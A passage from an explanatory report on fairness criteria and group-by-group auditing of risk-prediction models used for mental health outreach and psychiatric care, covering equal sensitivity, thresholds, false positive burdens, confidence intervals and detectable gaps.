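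They reject demographic parity for two reasons that apply to outreach. First, a model could pick the people most in need in A and pick almost at random in B, and still flag the same share of each. This can happen without ill intent if the developers have little training data on B. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. If the invented service had 1,200 places and could foresee every crisis, it would call 10% of A and 20% of B, and that list would violate demographic parity.

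Equal opportunity also shifts the burden of weak predictions from patients to the service. Without it, a group whose records predict crises poorly gets fewer useful calls. With it, the service has to close that gap, for example by making more calls to the group, many of them unnecessary, or by finding better information. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an incentive to collect data that predict well for everyone. A mental health trust with sparse records on some groups would have this incentive, but it is weakened because the trust could also meet the criterion by calling fewer people in the better-predicted group.

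Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, worked through the choice of fairness criterion with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. The office wanted to prepare social service plans, as an alternative to ordinary prosecution, for people likely to return with a new minor offence, and could prepare about 150. The model scored 415,614 people, of whom 18,374 had a new case or jail booking in the following six months. Staff would use a plan only if the person came back, so wrongly flagging someone wasted some staff time but had almost no effect on that person. Someone the model missed could lose a chance of help.

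That reasoning supports comparing missed cases, but some measures of them are useless for a short list. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. With 150 places for more than 18,000 people, it exceeds 99% in every group. Sensitivity, which is one minus this rate, is easier to compare. It was 0.66% for White people and 0.81% in the group the model served best. The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. In a small programme it is almost the same as the base rate, so no choice of list could equalise it between groups whose base rates differ. Even the balanced list in the invented service leaves it at 7.9% in A and 16.7% in B.

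Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) again chose equal sensitivity in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, which examined four public programmes, including mental health outreach in Johnson County. They point out that when the length of the list is fixed, overall PPV and overall sensitivity rise and fall together. For example, a list of 600 with 300 correct flags has a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 25%, and one with 330 has a PPV of 55% and a sensitivity of 27.5%. A service with a fixed capacity can therefore use either figure to measure how well the whole list works, but it has to decide separately how to divide the correct flags between groups.

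Equal sensitivity leaves the relative difference in need between groups unchanged. If calls prevent one in five crises among the people they reach, the balanced list lowers the crisis rate from 10% to 9.5% in A and from 20% to 19% in B, so B's rate is still double. The Los Angeles team therefore offered a second option, in which sensitivity rises in proportion to the base rate. On an expanded list, this gave sensitivities of 1.04% for Black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for White people. In the invented service, the same rule would give B twice the sensitivity of A. If PPV stayed at 50%, the service would call 300 people from each group and reach 37.5% of those in need in B and 18.75% in A.

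Equal sensitivity is fairer if a service wants to treat people in the same situation alike, and proportional sensitivity is fairer if it explicitly aims to close a gap. A service that chooses proportional sensitivity should be able to explain to a person in A why they are half as likely to be called as a similar person in B.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates as a goal. They argue that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. Suppose an outreach call costs c and has a benefit of b if the person is heading for a crisis. Calling someone with a risk of r has an average benefit of r × b, so the call is worthwhile if r is greater than c/b. If a useful call is worth five times its cost, the service should call everyone whose risk is above 20%, whatever their race,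 sex or age.

Equalising sensitivity usually requires group-specific thresholds. The service might then call someone in group B with a 25% risk and skip someone in group A with a 35% risk. That is hard to justify to the person in group A, who has the greater need and loses the call because of their group.

Rodolfa and colleagues give two answers to this in the Los Angeles study. The better one is that developers often make the same trade already, by choosing a slightly less accurate model because it is fairer. Some people who would have been on the more accurate model's list lose their place, just as they would with group-specific thresholds, but nobody can see who they are. Openly adjusting the thresholds makes the trade visible. The second answer is that the trade was small in this case. Among 150 people on the list, about 106 returned after the team equalised sensitivity, compared with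 109 before.

A shortage of places also weakens the case for a single threshold, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. Their argument works best when a service can act on everyone above the threshold. The invented service has half as many places as people in need, so many people who deserve a call will not get one under any rule. A single threshold still finds the most cases if the scores are accurate, but policymakers may reasonably care how the calls are divided among people who all deserve one.

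The most serious difficulty is that people with equal scores may not have equal need. The argument for one threshold depends on each score being the person's true risk given everything the service could know. Calibration guarantees much less. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a bank that estimates risk only from an applicant's neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse nearly every Black applicant, including those who would repay.

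A mental health service can end up in the same position by accident. Suppose it has almost no records for a group with a base rate of 20%, and the model gives every member a risk of 20%. These scores are calibrated, but if the threshold is 30%, the service calls nobody in the group, even though one in five will have a crisis. In Birmingham, the model ranked patients with no entry for a year or more much less accurately than recently seen patients. Wherever one group uses services less, a realistic worry is that a single threshold will favour people with more records.

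Corbett-Davies and Goel would say that the remedy is better data, and in the long run they are right. With a group-specific threshold, the service only calls more people it knows little about, without learning which of them need help. But collecting better data can take years, and the service still has to fill this month's list.

### Gaps that come from the shape of risk

Sensitivity can differ between groups even when every predicted risk is correct and the threshold is the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of *infra-marginality*, because error rates describe everyone above or below the threshold, while equal treatment should be tested on the people right at it.

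Two new hypothetical groups, E and F, each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom will have a crisis. The model assigns every person their true risk, and the service fills its list starting with the people at highest risk.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk members | 100 people at 55% | 500 people at 15% |
| Lower-risk members | 900 people at 5% | 500 people at 5% |
| People who will have a crisis | 100 | 100 |
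| Sensitivity with 100 places | 55% | 0% |
| Sensitivity with 600 places | 55% | 75% |

The same model seems to discriminate against F when there are 100 places and against E when there are 600, even though the scores are unchanged and people with the same risk are treated the same.

Sensitivity also depends on who is registered. If the invented service enrolled another 1,000 members of B, each with a 5% risk, about 50 of them would have a crisis and few of those 50 would be on the list. Sensitivity in B would fall from 15% to about 13%, even though no existing member had lost anything and the service could reach 1,000 more people.

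This is a good reason not to call a model discriminatory because of a sensitivity gap alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring the gap. A group's base rate reflects its need, but the spread of estimated risk around that rate also depends on what the service knows. Suppose a short questionnaire could divide F's 500 higher-risk members into 100 people at 55% risk and 400 at 5%. The expected number of crises among them would still be 75, but F would now have exactly the same distribution of risk as E. The gap at 100 places came from missing information that the service could have collected.

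Corbett-Davies and Goel think that designers often have little room to do this, because the available data limit them. That is true of a court with a fixed criminal record, but a health service can ask people questions, link records from other services or check on people it has not seen for a while. So a sensitivity gap is best treated as a reason to investigate. If the scores rank people equally well in both groups and are calibrated in both, the gap probably reflects differences in how risk is spread. If the ranking is worse in the group that the list misses more often, the service should look for better information and consider extra places for that group in the meantime.

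### Counting cases or counting benefit

Equal opportunity compares the share of people in need who get a call in each group, but does not account for how much the call helps. On the balanced list, the service calls 200 of the 800 people heading for a crisis in A and 100 of the 400 in B, so the list meets the criterion. If the call prevents a fifth of the crises among those called in A but only a tenth in B, it prevents 40 crises in A (5% of the total) and 10 in B (2.5%), so members of B get half as much protection.

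In the Johnson County field trial, Rodolfa and colleagues found that outreach worked best for the people with the highest predicted risk of returning to jail. If a service meets equal opportunity by adding lower-scoring people from one group, that group's share of the cases may therefore rise by more than its share of the benefit.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) turn this into a general objection to fairness formulas in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a longer paper with the same title as Corbett-Davies and Goel's. They recommend that designers state what they want a policy to achieve and choose the policy that best achieves it. Their main example is a college that wants both strong students and a diverse class. They show that imposing some popular fairness criteria can leave the college with a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than it could have had.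 They contrast this with diabetes screening, where tests are plentiful and a policy's value is the sum of its value to each person.

Outreach is like a diabetes test in that people broadly agree on what a useful call is, and like college admissions in that places are limited. The Los Angeles project shows that the objection matters in practice. Equalising sensitivity there put fewer Black people on the list than the unadjusted ranking had, and found slightly fewer of the people who would return. If the city had wanted to find as many of those people as possible and to include more Black residents, equal sensitivity would have been worse for both aims. This is one reason the team also offered proportional sensitivity.

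Most services have no trial large enough to measure benefit in each group, so they would struggle to target benefit directly. In the Los Angeles study, Rodolfa and colleagues state that their use of equal sensitivity assumes the programme works equally well for everyone, and that this assumption needs testing. Equal sensitivity is a reasonable default until there is evidence that effects differ.

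### Equality that helps nobody

A service can meet equal opportunity by lowering sensitivity in the group where it is higher. The invented service could cut its list in A from 480 people to 240, keep B's list the same and leave the freed places unused. Sensitivity would then be 15% in both groups, which meets the criterion, but 120 people in A who were heading for a crisis would lose their call and nobody in B would gain one. A service that called nobody would also meet the criterion, because its sensitivity would be zero in both groups.

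Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down* and argue that many standard methods for making models fair do it to some degree. They object to losses that bring no gain to the other group. Such losses are hard to defend in medicine, where finding a disease early is valuable in itself and missing it harms the patient. They also think such losses can undermine solidarity and stigmatise the group the service is trying to treat fairly.

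Most reallocation under a fixed capacity is redistribution rather than levelling down. If the service moves 80 places from A to B to reach the balanced list, people in A lose calls and people in B gain them. That may or may not be right, and the service should defend it as redistribution. Levelling down becomes a risk when the adjustment leaves places empty, or when developers make the model worse at ranking A so that its errors match those in B. An auditor can check for it by comparing how many people in need the service reached in each group before and after the change. A fall in one group without a rise in the other is a sign of levelling down.

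Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum. For example, a minimum sensitivity of 20% in every group would require the invented service to reach 80 of the 400 people in need in B instead of 60. If PPV stayed at 50%, this would take 40 places from A, where sensitivity would fall from 30% to 27.5%. A larger budget could pay for the 40 calls without taking any from A. A minimum directs effort to the group that the service reaches least, and making another group worse off does not in itself help to meet it.

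The weakness of a minimum is that someone has to choose the number. A minimum of 20% might be out of reach for a programme with 50 places and pointlessly low for one with 5,000. A service could also meet the 20% minimum while reaching 60% of one group and 20% of another. For a service with a fixed number of places, a practical policy is to aim for equal sensitivity, forbid changes that lower one group's sensitivity without raising another's, and adopt a minimum when the service plans to expand.

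### When a flag is a burden

All of these arguments depend on people being better off for being on the list, which is not true of every list. A phone call can reveal someone's psychiatric history to a relative who answers. A visit can frighten a person who has had bad experiences of hospital. In some places, a concern about suicide leads to a police visit, and in the worst case to detention and treatment without consent. A person who was not heading for a crisis is then harmed and gets no benefit.

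The false positive rate is the natural measure of that harm. Chouldechova analysed a simple policy in which defendants with high-risk scores get a harsher penalty than others. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. The same calculation applies to outreach. If a flag from the balanced list meant a police visit, people in B who were not heading for a crisis would be 2.25 times as likely to receive one as their counterparts in A. When the flag meant an optional phone call, the same difference was a minor side effect of reaching more people in need.

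The framework that Rodolfa and colleagues used in Los Angeles therefore separates programmes that help from those that punish. For punitive uses, it lets a service divide false alarms by everyone in the group, by the people flagged, or by the people without the outcome (the false positive rate). On the balanced list, for example, false alarms make up 2.5% of everyone in A and 5% of everyone in B, but half of the flags in each group. The share of flags that are false matters to staff who must act on them, while the false positive rate matters more to members of the public who have done nothing to warrant a visit.

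Equalising false positive rates also has dangers, which Corbett-Davies and Goel describe using the Broward County data. They assume that the best threshold for detaining a defendant is a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equal false positive rates would require a threshold of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other, so courts would detain some low-risk people in one group and release some high-risk people in the other. They also made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse and found that the false positive rates matched when the AUC for that group had fallen to 0.57, which would make detention decisions for Black defendants close to random.

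A service whose flags carry a burden should therefore reduce the higher false positive rate, by raising the threshold for everyone or improving the predictions, and should never match the rates by adding false alarms in the other group. Equalized odds covers both kinds of error, so it may suit outreach in which a contact can both help and harm, but Hardt and colleagues show that meeting it may require some randomness in whom the model flags, which equal opportunity does not. Few clinicians would be happy to tell a patient that a visit was decided at random. Changing what a flag leads to is often better than changing the formula. If a nurse calls before anyone considers involving the police, most false alarms end with a conversation.

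### Violence predictions on psychiatric wards

When a flag leads to control, false positives can harm the people flagged. In 2026, researchers at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), a psychiatric hospital in Toronto, reported that a model for predicting violence on psychiatric wards had higher false positive rates for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men and for people the police had brought in. Staff who expect violence may watch a patient more closely or restrict their freedom, even if the patient would not have hurt anyone.

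Staff judgement at the same hospital had similar problems. Psychiatric News (2024) describes a study of staff ratings of patients' risk of violence, based on behaviour such as irritability, impulsivity and unwillingness to follow directions. The ratings were correct in 76% of cases, most often because staff rated a patient as low risk and no violence followed. They were much less accurate for Black patients, patients brought to the emergency department by police, and patients in supported or unstable housing. After adjustment, psychiatric diagnosis predicted a wrong high-risk rating better than race or housing did, and patients with bipolar disorder were among those affected.

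The adjusted result does not rule out racial bias in the ratings. If clinicians are more likely to give certain diagnoses to Black patients, adjusting for diagnosis removes part of the difference the study was meant to detect. A model trained on such ratings, or given them as inputs, could repeat their errors on every ward that adopted it.

A higher false positive rate does not by itself prove that a model is biased. According to Chouldechova's equation, a group with more recorded violence will have a higher false positive rate if PPV and sensitivity are equal across groups. Recorded violence also depends on which incidents staff write down. When staff act on a warning and prevent an assault, the warning counts as a false positive because the patient was never violent. If staff intervene more often with some groups, those groups will seem to have more false positives than they really do.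 But a calm patient who loses privileges because of a score bears the same burden whatever caused the error, so false positives deserve the most attention here.

The result for men shows how much the right criterion depends on how a model is used. If a model for voluntary outreach had a higher false positive rate for men than for women, some men who were not heading for a crisis would get an unnecessary offer of support, in a country such as the United States where men with a mental illness are less likely than women to be in treatment. On a ward, the same difference means that more men who would never be violent are treated as dangerous.

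The table shows which error to compare first for common uses of a flag. If a flag can have more than one consequence, the service should use the row for the most serious one.

| What does a flag lead to? | Which error to equalise? |
|---|---|
| An optional call, letter or visit, with few places | Missed cases: equal sensitivity (equal opportunity) |
| An optional offer, with places for most people in need | Missed cases: equal sensitivity, plus a check on the share of people in need among those not called |
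| Extra help for patients likely to drop out | Missed dropouts: equal sensitivity |
| A later place in the queue for patients likely to drop out | Likely attenders wrongly marked as dropouts: equal false positive rates |
| A contact that may be unwelcome or reveal private information | Both: equal sensitivity, with a limit on the gap in false positive rates |
| Police involvement, detention, or restrictions on a ward | False alarms: equal false positive rates, reached by lowering the higher rate |

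## Measuring a model's performance group by group

Once a service has chosen an outcome label and decided which error to equalise, an auditor has to measure how the model performs in each group. The arithmetic is easy, and the tables for the invented service have already shown most of it. Telling a real gap from chance variation in a small sample is much harder, and auditors often make it impossible through choices they make before calculating anything. A careful auditor first settles the groups and the test data, then measures errors at the service's own threshold, and then checks which gaps are too large to be chance.

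### Fix the groups in advance

An auditor should write down which groups to compare before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor could keep dividing patients in new ways until a gap appears, or merge groups until one disappears.

Researchers often have an innocent reason for merging groups. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 755,322 outpatient visits at UMass Memorial Health, a health system in Massachusetts. Few of the visits were by Asian, Native American or Pacific Islander patients, so the researchers combined these patients with people of unknown race in a group called "other". About 84% of the visits in that group were by people of unknown race, so its results are weak evidence of how well the models work for Asian or Native American patients.

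Patients whose race or age is not recorded need groups of their own, because a model may work badly for them. According to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities*, one suicide model had an AUC of 0.64 among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity and 0.83 among White patients. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested an emergency triage model on ambulance records. The model recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall and 67% among patients with no recorded age, although that group had only six such cases.

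Some groups are missing from the test data. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, researchers tested existing models on 13,761 patients, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native. One of those models had been validated on a sample with no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients, so its published accuracy did not show how well it would work for them.

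Error rates can also differ across combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom give an example with simulated psychiatric data in *Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*. Their model classifies patients as having schizophrenia or an affective disorder such as depression, and a false positive is a wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia. The false positive rate was 2.9 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. When the researchers also divided patients by sex, it was 5.2 times as high for Black men as for White men, while the rate for Black women was lower than for Black patients as a whole. An audit by race alone would have understated the problem for Black men and overstated it for Black women.

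Five categories of race, two of sex and three of age make 30 groups, most of which will be too small to judge. A sensible plan is to name a few combinations that staff or earlier research give reason to worry about, such as older Black women, and report the rest only as description. The auditor should also settle on a reference group. Wang and colleagues chose White men, but they note that Black women would be a better comparison for isolating the effect of gender, and that an overall average can mask gaps.

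### Test on later visits by new people

A model tested on data it has learned from looks more accurate than it is. Developers usually set aside a random share of the records for testing, but mental health data often have one record per visit, and one person may make many visits. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* used 15.2 million mental health visits by 1.5 million people, about ten each. A random split of visits puts some of a person's visits in the training data and others in the test data, and a single suicide attempt may count as the outcome of several of those visits. A flexible model can then score well on the test partly by identifying people from the training data.

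Josselyn and colleagues split their data by visit. Their best models for mental health clinics reached an AUC of 0.98, whereas models trained on primary care visits reached at most 0.83 in the same clinics. The change of setting probably explains much of the drop, but some of the 0.98 may come from patients with visits in both the training and test data. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, a Swedish study, avoided this problem by assigning all of a patient's visits to either training or testing.

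Splitting the data by patient still tests the model on the same years it was trained on. Coding habits, staff and referral routes change over time, so the auditor should test the model on visits from after the training period, since the service will also use it on later visits. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* judges other ways of checking a suicide prediction model by how closely their results match its performance on later visits.

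A model that has performed well elsewhere still needs to be tested locally. Josselyn and colleagues applied a published suicide model from seven other US health systems to local mental health visits, and the model identified 3% of the visits that preceded an attempt. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models and found that researchers had tested only 14 on outside data.

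### Measure at the threshold in use

The AUC summarises how well a model ranks everybody, but a service acts only on the top of the ranking. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) audits a model that helps UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, decide whom to contact and offer extra care. The model predicts who will go to an emergency department or have an unplanned hospital stay in the next 12 months. The table shows the audit's results for hospital stays at the cut-off score that staff use.

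| | White | Asian American and Pacific Islander | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.4% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| AUC | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.792 |
| Sensitivity | 39% | 30% | 51% |
| PPV | 20% | 21% | 34% |

The model has the same AUC for White patients as for Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, but it finds a smaller share of Asian American and Pacific Islander patients' hospital stays. A group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks members of that group against one another. If the model lowered every Asian American and Pacific Islander patient's score by ten points, their AUC would not change, but fewer of them would be above the threshold. The published figures imply that the model flagged about 8.6% of White patients and 5.3% of Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, a larger difference than expected from their base rates.

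Sensitivity alone can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues found that the model underestimated Black patients' risk relative to White patients', even though its sensitivity was highest for Black patients. A third of the Black patients it flagged went into hospital, compared with a fifth of the White patients. Sensitivity was highest for Black patients because many more of them had high scores. The audit therefore needs sensitivity, PPV, the false positive rate and calibration together.

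The choice of threshold can determine how well a model appears to perform. Josselyn and colleagues used a default cut-off of 50% predicted risk, although fewer than 0.2% of visits preceded a suicide attempt. One of their models, trained on mental health visits and tested on primary care visits, had a respectable AUC of 0.79 but a sensitivity of zero at that cut-off. A service that used the same ranking to offer a fixed number of places to the highest-risk patients would probably have found some of those who went on to attempt suicide.

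### Why the AUC falls inside each group

An AUC of 0.80 overall and 0.75 in every group is normal when group membership itself helps to predict the outcome. For example, if a model gave everyone in group A of the invented service a risk of 10% and everyone in group B a risk of 20%, the AUC within each group would be 0.5, no better than chance, because everyone in the group would have the same score.

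The overall AUC also counts pairs drawn from different groups. The model correctly ranks all 2.88 million pairs that match one of the 400 people in B who will have a crisis with one of the 7,200 in A who will not. It gets the 1.28 million reverse pairs (800 × 1,600) wrong. The 6.4 million pairs within groups are ties, which count as half right, so the overall AUC is 6.08 million out of 10.56 million, or 0.58. This is better than chance (0.5), even though the model uses only a person's group.

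The auditor should compare the groups' AUCs with one another, not with the overall AUC. If the overall AUC is lower than the AUC in every group, the model probably ranks people well within groups but sets one group's scores too low or too high.

Roller and colleagues use a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average PPV as the list grows from one person until it includes everyone with the outcome. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the AUPRC was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. The AUPRC tends to be lower in groups with a lower base rate, and 9% of the Black patients in the test died, compared with 12% of all patients, so part of the gap would appear even if the model ranked both groups equally well.

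### Check calibration near the threshold

To check calibration, the auditor sorts each group's members into bands by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each band with the share who had the outcome. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked calibration, even for the whole population, for only 15 of the 167 models.

A group's average error can be small even when its error in one band is large. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) found that, in simulated data, the error in a group's worst band averaged about 34 percentage points, compared with 7 points across all bands. The bands around the threshold matter most, because errors there change who gets a call.

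Training a model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, as the UC Davis team did, inflates all its predicted risks. Observed hospital stays were closer to the predictions for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients, which Gupta and colleagues describe as slightly better calibration. This difference is a problem for an outreach list because a Black patient was more likely to end up in hospital than a White patient with the same score, yet both get the same priority.

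### Put an interval around every figure

The invented service finds 60 of the 400 people in B who are heading for a crisis, a sensitivity of 15%. Another 400 similar people would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and for a share p of n people the simple version is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The range for group B is 15% plus or minus 3.5 points, or about 11.5% to 18.5%. For group A, with 240 of 800 (30%), it is about 27% to 33%.

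Now suppose that only 20 people in B were heading for a crisis and the model flagged three of them. Sensitivity is again 15%, but the simple formula gives a range that starts below zero. The *Wilson interval*, which works better for small counts, runs from about 5% to 36%.

If the model finds 60 of 400 people in need in B, the auditor can conclude that it finds a smaller share of them than in A. The gap is 15 points, with an interval of about 10 to 20, and the service should look for the cause. If the model finds 3 of 20, the true share in B could plausibly be as low as 5% or slightly higher than in A. Even if the true sensitivity in B were 30%, as in A, the model would find three or fewer of the 20 about 11% of the time. The auditor can report only that there were too few cases to tell whether the model's sensitivity differs between the groups.

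The precision of each measure depends on a different count, so in a group of 5,000 people where few have the outcome, the false positive rate may be very precise and the sensitivity almost unknown. A common rule of thumb, which newer methods have since refined, is to test a model on at least 100 people with the outcome. With 100 such people in a group, a sensitivity of 15% would still have an interval of about 9% to 23%.

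Counting repeated visits separately makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the 20 people in B had three visits each before their crisis, and the model flagged the same three people every time. The auditor would count 9 correct flags out of 60, and the Wilson interval would shrink to about 8% to 26%, although the extra visits added no information. To avoid this, the auditor can resample people instead of visits. A computer draws people at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original group, keeps all of each person's visits, and recalculates the sensitivity. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found 49 models and validations whose data could include several visits per person, and for 24 of them the sample size was reported only in visits.

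### One patient, and the four-fifths rule

In the UMass study, sensitivity and PPV were sometimes zero for Black patients, which Josselyn and colleagues call unfair treatment. But they also report that the primary care test data contained only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, among 3,698 visits by Black patients, so a zero in that setting is weak evidence that the model performs worse for them.

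With one case, sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. The model that the team trained and tested on primary care found 44% of the attempts overall, so even if it worked equally well for everyone, it would miss a single case more often than not. The Wilson interval for zero out of one runs from 0% to 79%. Resampling would hide this uncertainty by giving an interval with no width, because every resample containing that patient has a sensitivity of zero.

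The mental health test data included twelve Black patients with a suicide attempt, enough to reveal a very large drop in a model's performance but not a moderate gap. If a model detected none of the twelve, the confidence interval for the share it detects would run from 0% to about 24%. The best models detected 91% of attempts overall in these data, so detecting none would be strong evidence that the model fails for Black patients.

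Josselyn and colleagues also judged their models by the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. They applied it to two ratios between groups, one for the share flagged and one for sensitivity. They call the second an equalized odds ratio, but it leaves out false positives, so it measures equal opportunity. For race, both ratios were below 0.60 in three of their four tests.

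The fourth test shows a weakness of the rule, which is that a model can easily get equal rates by flagging many people with little precision. A model trained on primary care visits and tested on mental health visits flagged racial groups at almost equal rates, with a ratio of 0.97. It flagged about 15% of all visits, and only about 1% of those preceded an attempt.

Like demographic parity, the ratio of shares flagged does not account for need. The hypothetical service would score a perfect 1.0, while a list of everyone heading for a crisis would score 0.5 and fail.

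Applying the rule to sensitivity avoids that problem but creates others. If a model finds 95% of the people in need in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes. But people in need in the second group are four times as likely to be missed (20% compared with 5%).

Small counts make any ratio unstable. If the model finds 3 of 20 people in B and 30% in A, the ratio is 0.5. Two more correct flags in B would raise it to 0.83 and turn a clear failure into a pass. In the simulated psychiatric data, the rates behind the ratio of 5.2 match 7 wrong diagnoses among 25 Black men and 4 among 74 White men. The interval around that ratio runs from about 1.7 to 16, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. In the same data, the false positive rate for Asian women rose from zero to 3% when Wang and colleagues removed race from the model's inputs, a difference of one woman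 out of 33.

Ratios still describe gaps better when rates are low, as with the false positive rates on the balanced list. They need to be reported with an interval and the underlying counts, and a fixed pass mark of 0.8 adds nothing.

### Work out which gaps the audit could have found

Before comparing groups, an auditor can calculate the smallest gap the data would reliably reveal. Roy and colleagues use a formula that depends on n, the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group:

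smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/n)

The 0.3 is the assumed sensitivity. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size with the usual 5% significance test.

| People with the outcome in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41 points |
| 50 | 26 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 400 | 9 points |
| 1,300 | 5 points |

With 400 people in need in B, the audit can easily detect the 15-point gap in the invented service. If B were the service's Black patients, half of those 400 were women, and a quarter of the women were over 65, only 50 would be older Black women. The audit would probably miss a 15-point gap for them. The auditors could combine several years of data or add records from other services, but if neither is possible, they should report that they don't know whether such a gap exists.

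Roy and colleagues tested KAISEN, an audit pipeline, on synthetic data so that they knew which gaps were real. They simulated 16 prediction tasks, including depression, with 12,000 patients each, and compared groups by 15 characteristics such as race, sex, age and income. For each characteristic, they took the largest difference between any two groups in sensitivity or in the false positive rate. To test whether that gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the group labels among people with the same outcome 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a gap at least as large.

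The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether it was statistically significant. The rank correlation between a characteristic's average gap and the number of tasks in which it was significant was 0.56. When the researchers divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data, the correlation rose to 0.78. Race had a larger gap than food security (27 points compared with 19), but it was significant in 11 of the 16 tasks, while food security was significant in all 16. This was because the smallest racial group had about nine people with the outcome, compared with 123 in the smaller food security group.

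The model's performance differed by 11 points between age groups. This gap was never statistically significant, but there was only enough data to reliably detect a gap of 33 points or more. A reader who saw only the significance test might think that the model worked equally well at every age.

By this measure, 12 of the 15 characteristics had gaps too small for the data to detect reliably. Seven of those 12 gaps were still significant in every task, so the formula, which is based only on the smallest group, is a rough guide. The three combinations of characteristics that the researchers examined had the largest gaps, with an average of 70 points for race combined with insurance. Some of these groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the team did not test them because it had not set a minimum group size in advance.

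Roy and colleagues wrote the simulation, so the gaps are not estimates for real patients. The effect of small groups follows from arithmetic, though, so real audits will face it too. Their tool for finding the cause of a gap could also miss the gap. When they planted a gap and ran the tool on the wrong input variables, it reported no important gap in 36 of 48 runs, and its output gave no sign that the variables were wrong.

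### Allow for the number of comparisons

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap at the 5% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false findings among the reported ones. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each, equal to 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

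Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.60, and their respective significance limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Four of the p-values are below 0.05, but only the first two are below their own limits.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. A service looking for harm to its own patients should therefore report every gap with its confidence interval, and use the correction only to decide which gaps to describe as established. Naming two or three main comparisons in advance also helps, because fewer tests need less correction.

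### An audit inside a health system

The UC Davis framework, BE-FAIR, is an example of an audit done as part of ordinary work. Calculating performance by group is only one of its nine steps. A team of specialists in population health, equity and information technology met regularly for two years. Before building the model, they wrote down their aims, reviewed how the health system had treated local communities, and looked for missing data in each possible input. Then they compared the model's performance in 114,311 patients by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood.

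The neighbourhood results also show that a model can have similar AUCs but different sensitivity across groups. For hospital stays, the AUC was 0.769 and sensitivity was 46% in the areas with the least healthy living conditions, compared with 0.765 and 27% in the areas with the healthiest. The model also underestimated risk in the least healthy areas. Its calibration did not differ by gender.

The team kept its threshold, partly because staff could not contact more people. It made most of its changes to the outreach. Some patients had said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling at different times of the month. The team also trained staff to collect better data from patients with memory problems and wrote a standard phrase to tell patients that a model had selected them.

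Gupta and colleagues dropped 31,470 of the 145,781 patients (21.6%) in their audit because of missing values, including all of the roughly 14,000 people with no recorded race or ethnicity. They found no substantive differences between patients with and without missing values. But they report that patients of unknown race had clinical conditions that made it hard to answer survey questions, and their results include no figures for this group.

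The model's AUC for emergency visits was highest among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, at 0.909, but only eight of them made such a visit. Its sensitivity for this group was 75%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 97%.

The health system had also chosen the use of hospital care as the outcome before the team began, so the audit could not detect the kind of error that the cost label hid. Most services could still copy the approach. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a part-time statistical analyst is enough, including for models bought from a vendor.

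### Keep measuring after launch

A performance gap between groups can open after a model goes into use, so some auditors set an automatic alarm. Roy and colleagues tested a common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method. It measures the gap in each new batch of patients, adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds its usual level, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

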